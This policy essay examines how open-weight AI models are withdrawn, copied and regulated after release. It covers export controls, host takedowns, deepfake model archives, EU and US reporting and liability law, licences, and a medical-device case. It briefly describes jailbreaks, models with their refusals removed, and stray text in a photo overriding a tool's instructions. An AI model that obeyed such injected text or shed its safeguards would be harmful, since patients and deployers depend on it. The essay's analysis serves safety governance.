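On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it and Claude Mythos 5 for all users. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar every foreign national from the models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But to keep the models available, Anthropic would have had to enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

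Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak. According to DW, Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were minor and that rival systems had them too. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government had not published the order when Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

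Anthropic could cut off everyone who used the models through its service, but Microsoft could not cut off people who had already saved a copy of WizardLM-2.

*When the Model Retires* (2026) studied how open-source applications replaced hosted models that companies had retired. When Anthropic retired three older Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 86 and 98 per cent of the migrations happened only after the shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one interface, only 13 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown, though replacing the interface meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning. If many deployers change models only when the old one stops working, deleting an open-weight model from a host will not prompt most of them to act, because downloaded copies keep working.

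Taking a model off a hosting site will interrupt software that downloads the file from the site each time it starts. But Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment may download a model once and never use the public version again, and that cloud companies may store their own copies. Removal would therefore interrupt some small projects and automated tests but would not affect many of the biggest services.

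### What happened to use after a removal

Nobody seems to have published download figures for a withdrawn model from both before and after its removal, with re-uploaded copies included. For Civitai, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) covers only the period before the ban. It found almost 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, and people had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Without a matching count from after the ban, it is impossible to say how many of Civitai's users moved elsewhere and how many stopped.

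The evidence about supply is better. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 image models on eight sites that the models' publishers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people. Of the study's models that an archive site added that April, 79 per cent arrived on the 24th, all of them from Civitai.

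By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of these models. Civitai had removed 997 of them, or 12 per cent, but people could still get those 997 through the archive. These figures don't show what share of all banned models is still available, because they leave out banned models that nobody archived.

In the study, the archive's links led to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. A host could therefore remove many copies by investigating a few hundred accounts. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share checksums of banned files so that each can recognise exact copies. An uploader can defeat this by altering the file slightly, but the altered copy would also be harder for its intended users to find, because the index of deleted Civitai models lets people search by checksum.

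Researchers have made a before-and-after comparison for websites that share deepfake images, but not for model hosts. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three forums before and after a large deepfake site closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against deepfake images. They used activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how active its deepfake section would have been without these events. Afterwards, deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums.

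The study gives reason not to assume that users give up when a site closes. But activity on one forum began rising before the closure, and the study measured only forums that stayed open, so it cannot establish whether total activity rose or fell. The findings may also not apply to models, because joining another forum is easier than finding a copy of a deleted model and learning to run it.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that precautions still matter after one harmful model is available, rejecting what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that they are pointless. Part of the evidence comes from three generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The developer filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2, but apparently not for version 1 or the later SDXL. Searches for sexual images on Civitai returned at least 179,000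 results for version 1, more than 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for version 2. People could have trained the missing ability back into version 2, but few seem to have done so.

They may not have bothered because they could use version 1. The obstacle clearly changed which model people chose, but it is less clear that it reduced the number of sexual images they made. Taking down a model has the same weakness if an equally useful one remains on the site.

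Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* describes removal as a real barrier to casual misusers. This view is more convincing than the claim that removal is futile, because someone who searches only for the original name may conclude that the model is gone, even though a member of the archivists' group can quickly find a copy with a meaningless name. Any estimate of the barrier's size is still a guess.

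### How hosts apply their own rules

Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, prohibits content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code, but the site hosts thousands of uncensored models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models from the same publisher stayed up, including one that supposedly refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

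Hugging Face seems to have acted more on the model's advertised purpose than on its capabilities. If so, a publisher can avoid removal by writing a blander description. Alan Woodward, a security expert who wants a discussion of Hugging Face's hosting policy, accepts that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities, which is an argument for leaving some of them up. The policy allows case-by-case decisions about models, but ConductAtlas notes that it does not define the criteria or the process, so publishers and victims cannot easily predict the result.

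Hugging Face can act fast when a violation is obvious. On 24 November 2026, security researchers found an account publishing supposed models that contained software for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). But Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of the re-uploaded models of real people stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

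A model with an unpatched jailbreak is a harder case than either of these, because its publisher may have done nothing wrong and many people use it for ordinary work. It is also awkward to report because, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Reporting a new class of jailbreaks this way could alert attackers before deployers have a filter, so the developer should contact the host privately.

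Hosts have much more control over models they run themselves. Hugging Face offers cloud tools called Spaces, which let people use a model without downloading it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit of these tools by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The audit found that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman when plainly asked to, and that only 3 per cent of the tools audited had any moderation. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. Hugging Face could filter these tools' output or switch them off, which it cannot do to a downloaded copy.

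### Other points of control

Most people who use a model rely on other companies to run it, sell access to it or distribute an app built on it. Each of these companies can stop some uses that a hosting site cannot.

| Point of control | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Use on rented servers, if they can identify the model | Use on private computers |
| Paid inference services | Use through their own service, immediately | Use through a rival service or a downloaded copy |
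| App stores | New installations of apps built on the model | Use through websites or desktop programs |
| Payment processors | Card payments to a host or service | Free sharing and payment in cryptocurrency |
| Export rules | Supply of a hosted model, or of unpublished weights, to foreigners | Use of copies already abroad |

Inference services matter most for people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model. Wang and colleagues found two services offering 3,930 entries for the image models in their study, and one company accounted for all but two of them. If that company stopped offering a model, it could affect more casual users than removing many download pages would, though neither service publishes usage figures.

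But some services compete by offering models that refuse less. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in September that a start-up was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The start-up said the model would still not generate text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. The US government's voluntary safety checks did not cover open-source models, and no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. If a responsible inference service turns a customer away, the customer can therefore go to a less responsible one.

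Payment processors have already changed hosts' behaviour. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, which shares image models as Civitai does, came under the same kind of pressure and temporarily restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities. Creators of such models were running out of easy places to publish them. However, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew. Payment processors are also unlikely to act on a jailbreak in a general-purpose model, since it does not threaten their reputation as pornography does.

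Export rules work best before release, while one company still holds the weights. If a government later barred a host from supplying a model to foreigners, the host would have to check every downloader's nationality or remove the model for everyone, as Anthropic did. Foreigners who already had the weights could keep using and sharing them.

### Removing the model in the invented case

People downloaded the company's model 2 million times in seven months, or about 286,000 times a month. At that rate, another six months would add 1.71 million downloads and bring the total to 3.71 million. If the company removed the flawed version and 20 per cent of the people who would have downloaded it found a copy elsewhere, the total would be 2.34 million, or 37 per cent lower. In practice, interest in a model usually fades, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

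The company should remove the flawed files but keep the model's page, because people will look there for the warning. Unofficial copies often lack one. Eighty per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that stored the archive's files had no model card or an empty one. Some users would need the old files, since an adapter usually works only with the base model it was trained on. The company could supply those files on request, along with the warning and the filter, until it could offer a repaired base model.

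It should not ask hosts to delete all 150 derivatives in which it found the flaw. Many of them are useful, and a filter would help their users more than removing the model would. It could reasonably ask hosts to remove any version whose publisher advertises the jailbreak as a feature.

The company could also collect the before-and-after figures that are missing elsewhere by recording monthly downloads of its model, every copy it could find and several comparable models, starting three months before the removal. If downloads of its own model and the copies fell from 286,000 a month to 60,000 while downloads of the comparable models rose by 200,000 a month, most users probably switched models. If the models they switched to have the same flaw, the removal has done little to reduce the number of vulnerable copies.

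## Who is answerable for copies nobody controls

In the hypothetical case, the company voluntarily tested derivatives, wrote to deployers and removed the flawed files. The law would have required a medical device maker to do much of this. Device and drug regulators can require such work because a named firm remains responsible for each product after the sale. For a public model, the responsible party could be the developer who published the weights, someone who modified them, the host that stores them or the deployer that runs them. European law gives each of them duties in some circumstances, but it does not cover many of the copies that matter.

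### The developer

The EU AI Act applies to published weights because offering a general-purpose model for download counts as placing it on the market. But it exempts some open models from part of the rules. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and not make money from it. PPC Land reports that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, or by collecting personal data from people who want access, unless it needs the data strictly for security.

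A developer who qualifies for the exemption does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption therefore leaves the insurer without technical documentation that would help it judge a newly discovered flaw.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, whether or not the weights are public. If the company in the invented case used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, it would have no duty to report incidents under the AI Act unless the Commission designated its model as having systemic risk. The Commission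 might still be able to request a recall under Article 93.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected products, comes closer to the continuing duties of a device maker. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties cover products put on the market before the Act's main obligations begin in December 2027. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, they also continue after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

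It is unclear whether this Act covers published weights. The legal text, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026) interprets this as any code that lets someone give a computer orders. The program that runs a model clearly meets that description. A file of weights contains only numbers for the program to use, so a developer could argue that it is data. The better argument for including weights is practical, because they determine what the product does and an attacker can exploit a weakness in them as readily as one in the program. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that it left the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

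Even if weights count as software, the manufacturer's duties do not apply to free and open-source software that nobody makes money from. The Act places lighter duties on "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of open-source software is a steward for the free one. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. The European Commission confirms that they face no fines under the Act.

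A steward's duty to inform users is narrower and applies only when a severe incident affects the computer systems that the steward provides for development. A steward could therefore report an exploited jailbreak to the authorities without being legally required to tell the insurer.

An open-weight developer might not qualify for this lighter regime, because the Act defines open-source software as having openly shared source code, and most developers don't release their training code. The Act also covers free products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. If a court treated training code as the model's source code, a company that released its weights for free to promote its other services could therefore have the full duties of a manufacturer.

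A vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. The insurer's customer might meet this test by attacking the photo tool, but someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer would not, since they own the system. Even a developer with full duties would therefore have nothing to report about the private misuse that worries regulators most.

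The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows injured people to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but covers open-weight models supplied commercially or built into products that earn money. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the version that the invented company released earlier.

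For later releases, the directive gives commercial developers a reason to publish patches. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if supplying it was within its control. The directive's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, add that this liability should not apply when the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. A developer could therefore protect itself by publishing a patch, even if some copies are never updated. But the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, and excludes purely financial loss. Someone defrauded with a letter written by the insurer's photo tool would have to rely on other law.

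### People who modify the model

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing the original took, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

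For the invented company's model, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and a fine-tune that took 10²⁰ would use one twenty-thousandth of that. Probably none of the makers of the 3,000 derivatives would become providers, even if they had removed every refusal. The threshold spares people who adapt models for ordinary work, but it is a poor measure of danger because removing safeguards takes little computing.

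Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed. Whether a modification is substantial depends on what it does to the product, and the law firm CMS regards fine-tuning as a strong indicator. The Product Liability Directive also treats substantial modifiers as manufacturers. A company selling a derivative could therefore have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about an attack under the Cyber Resilience Act, yet have no provider's duties under the AI Act. A hobbyist who shares a merged model for free would not have to report under either act.

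The original developer does not take on a second set of AI Act duties by repairing its model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, however much computing it uses. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a security update is not usually a substantial modification unless it changes the product's purpose or adds risks the manufacturer did not foresee.

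### The host

Hosts are best placed to warn people who download a model, but they have very little duty to do so. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, storing products on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying them on the market (reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 20*). A host becomes a distributor, with duties to check products and act on known faults, only if it supplies them commercially.

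*The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that hosts will face liability for foreseeable harm when they distribute models commercially. This may be right for a host that sells a model under its own name, but is harder to justify for one that stores other people's free files. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can lose its protection from liability. But a general-purpose model with an unpatched jailbreak is not usually illegal, so this rule would not force a host to remove it or display a warning.

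### The deployer

The insurer's duties depend partly on how it offers the photo tool. Under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an app that customers install is a product, but a service they reach only through a web browser generally is not. Processing by a remote model is part of the product if the insurer is responsible for its design and the app could not perform one of its functions without it. The insurer could therefore have a 24-hour reporting duty for the model in its app but not for the same model on its website.

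The insurer would not have to report every flaw in the base model. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in someone else's component only if an attacker has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to choose components with care, deal with vulnerabilities in them, report those vulnerabilities to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix they write. This would make some of the community repair described earlier a legal duty, though a manufacturer need not report to a component's maintainer if there no longer is one.

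The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 15 requires such systems to resist deliberate attempts to bypass their safeguards. Whoever provides the finished system has this duty, even when the weakness came from the base model. The insurer's tool is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not descriptions of damaged cars. In July, lawmakers postponed the rules for systems on that list until 2 December 2027, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*.

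### American law after a model's release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on a model by the time they release it, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law has no exemption for open weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. Neither law requires a developer to repair a published model or find its users.

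All the main reporting duties for AI developers begin with harm or an attack.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | Without undue delay |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
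| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident of a similar kind | 72 hours |

In the invented case, researchers found the flaw before anyone had reported harm. Even if the model were large enough to fall under all four laws, the discovery alone would not require a report. European device law is stricter, since a manufacturer must act on a systematic fault that could lead to an incident. A similar rule for models could require developers to report a serious class of jailbreak once they confirm it, with the details kept confidential until deployers have a filter.

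Federal proposals focus on the decision to release a model. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. They had not published a text by mid-September, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

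The Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework that followed as a de facto licensing system. But the framework was still secret in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Any American rule on weights may also face a free-speech objection. Those who raise it reason that courts have treated computer code as speech and that weights resemble code, so a ban on publishing weights is censorship. The legal publication Lawfare traces the argument to *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software. The court withdrew that opinion, but other courts adopted its reasoning, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Another Lawfare article goes further, arguing that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because they model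 expressive activity.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment objection to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, weak, though its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. The earlier cases involved source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can read a model's opinions from its weights. Even in *Corley*, the court upheld an order against distributing the program. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

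The free-speech objection is strongest against a rule that requires permission to publish. A duty to fix a flaw or report it confidentially restricts publication much less. A compulsory warning forces a developer to speak, but US courts often allow governments to require factual, uncontroversial statements about commercial products. Congress would therefore probably have more freedom to regulate what developers do after a release than to control the release itself.

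### China's guidance

China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework is guidance and does not by itself make a developer legally liable for old copies. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee that issued the first version in 2024, recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. These recommendations would help with a flaw found after release if they led developers and hosts to agree in advance who would warn whom. China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public. These companies must correct a model that produces illegal content and report the matter, so in China too the strongest duties fall on the deployer.

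### Licences as a private substitute

A developer can try to impose by contract duties that the law does not. OpenRAIL is a family of licences that let people share and modify a model but forbid listed harmful uses. The OpenRAIL licence released with early Stable Diffusion models also requires users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the model, which is the closest open-model licences have come to requiring users to install a fix.

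The clause is vague, however. A deployer that tested an update and kept the old version because the update broke its product might still have made reasonable efforts. The latest version may also be a new model with different abilities rather than a fix for the old one. Anyone who passes on an OpenRAIL model must include the use restrictions in their own terms, but the licence doesn't list the update clause as one of those restrictions, so the clause may not apply to users of derivatives.

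Most current releases have no licence clause requiring users to update. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models use permissive licences, most commonly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63), neither of which has such a clause. The Qwen family, which includes multimodal models, mostly uses Apache 2.0. A developer cannot add the requirement to copies already released under Apache 2.0, because the licence is irrevocable.

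Nobody seems to have enforced the OpenRAIL clause in court, and a developer who tried would face several problems. Chae and colleagues point out that open-source licences rest on copyright, and that weights may not qualify for it because it generally requires a human author. US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, since users may never have seen or accepted them. The developer would also be unlikely to find out who is still running an old version.

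A clearer clause could still influence companies that want to avoid legal trouble, and their insurers' lawyers would probably take it seriously. For example, it could require commercial deployers to provide a security contact, and to either install a recommended filter or patch within 30 days or record why they did not.

### A medical device built on an open model

Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes the invented company's model to read photographs of wounds and suggest how urgently patients need treatment. It sells the tool under its own name to 120 European hospitals. The tool is a medical device, so the manufacturer is responsible for its safety under the EU's device regulation. It cannot pass this responsibility back to the model's developer, even if a flaw was already in the developer's weights or the developer has since closed.

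When the manufacturer sees the company's notice, it has to find out whether the flaw could harm patients. A nurse who used a jailbreak to write a fraudulent letter would be misusing the device, and the manufacturer should record the case. But the same weakness might let stray text in a photograph override the tool's instructions and cause it to rate an infected wound as harmless. If tests confirmed this, the manufacturer would have to start corrective action.

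Unlike the developer, the manufacturer knows who has its product. It can send all 120 hospitals a field safety notice, tell staff to assess wounds themselves for now, and supply a filter or an update. If 117 hospitals confirm that they have followed the instructions, it can phone the other three. It must also test any patch on wound photographs before installing it, because an update that stopped the tool recognising infections would be worse than the jailbreak. A significant change to the device may need new approval, so hospitals might have to rely on the temporary measures for months.

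American medical device law leads to a similar result. Makers of internet-connected medical devices must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, and a list of software components, including open-source ones. These manufacturers have good reason to prefer a base model whose developer promises security notices and patches by contract. Enough such customers could persuade developers to provide support that no law requires.

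The manufacturer's duties cover only its own device, not other products built on the same model. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws to a component's maintainer, but it excludes medical devices. If the wound tool's manufacturer discovered a new flaw in the base model, it would have to warn its 120 hospitals, but that Act would not require it to tell the model's developer. Lawmakers could extend the reporting rule to medical devices so that the insurer and other deployers would also benefit from what the manufacturer found.
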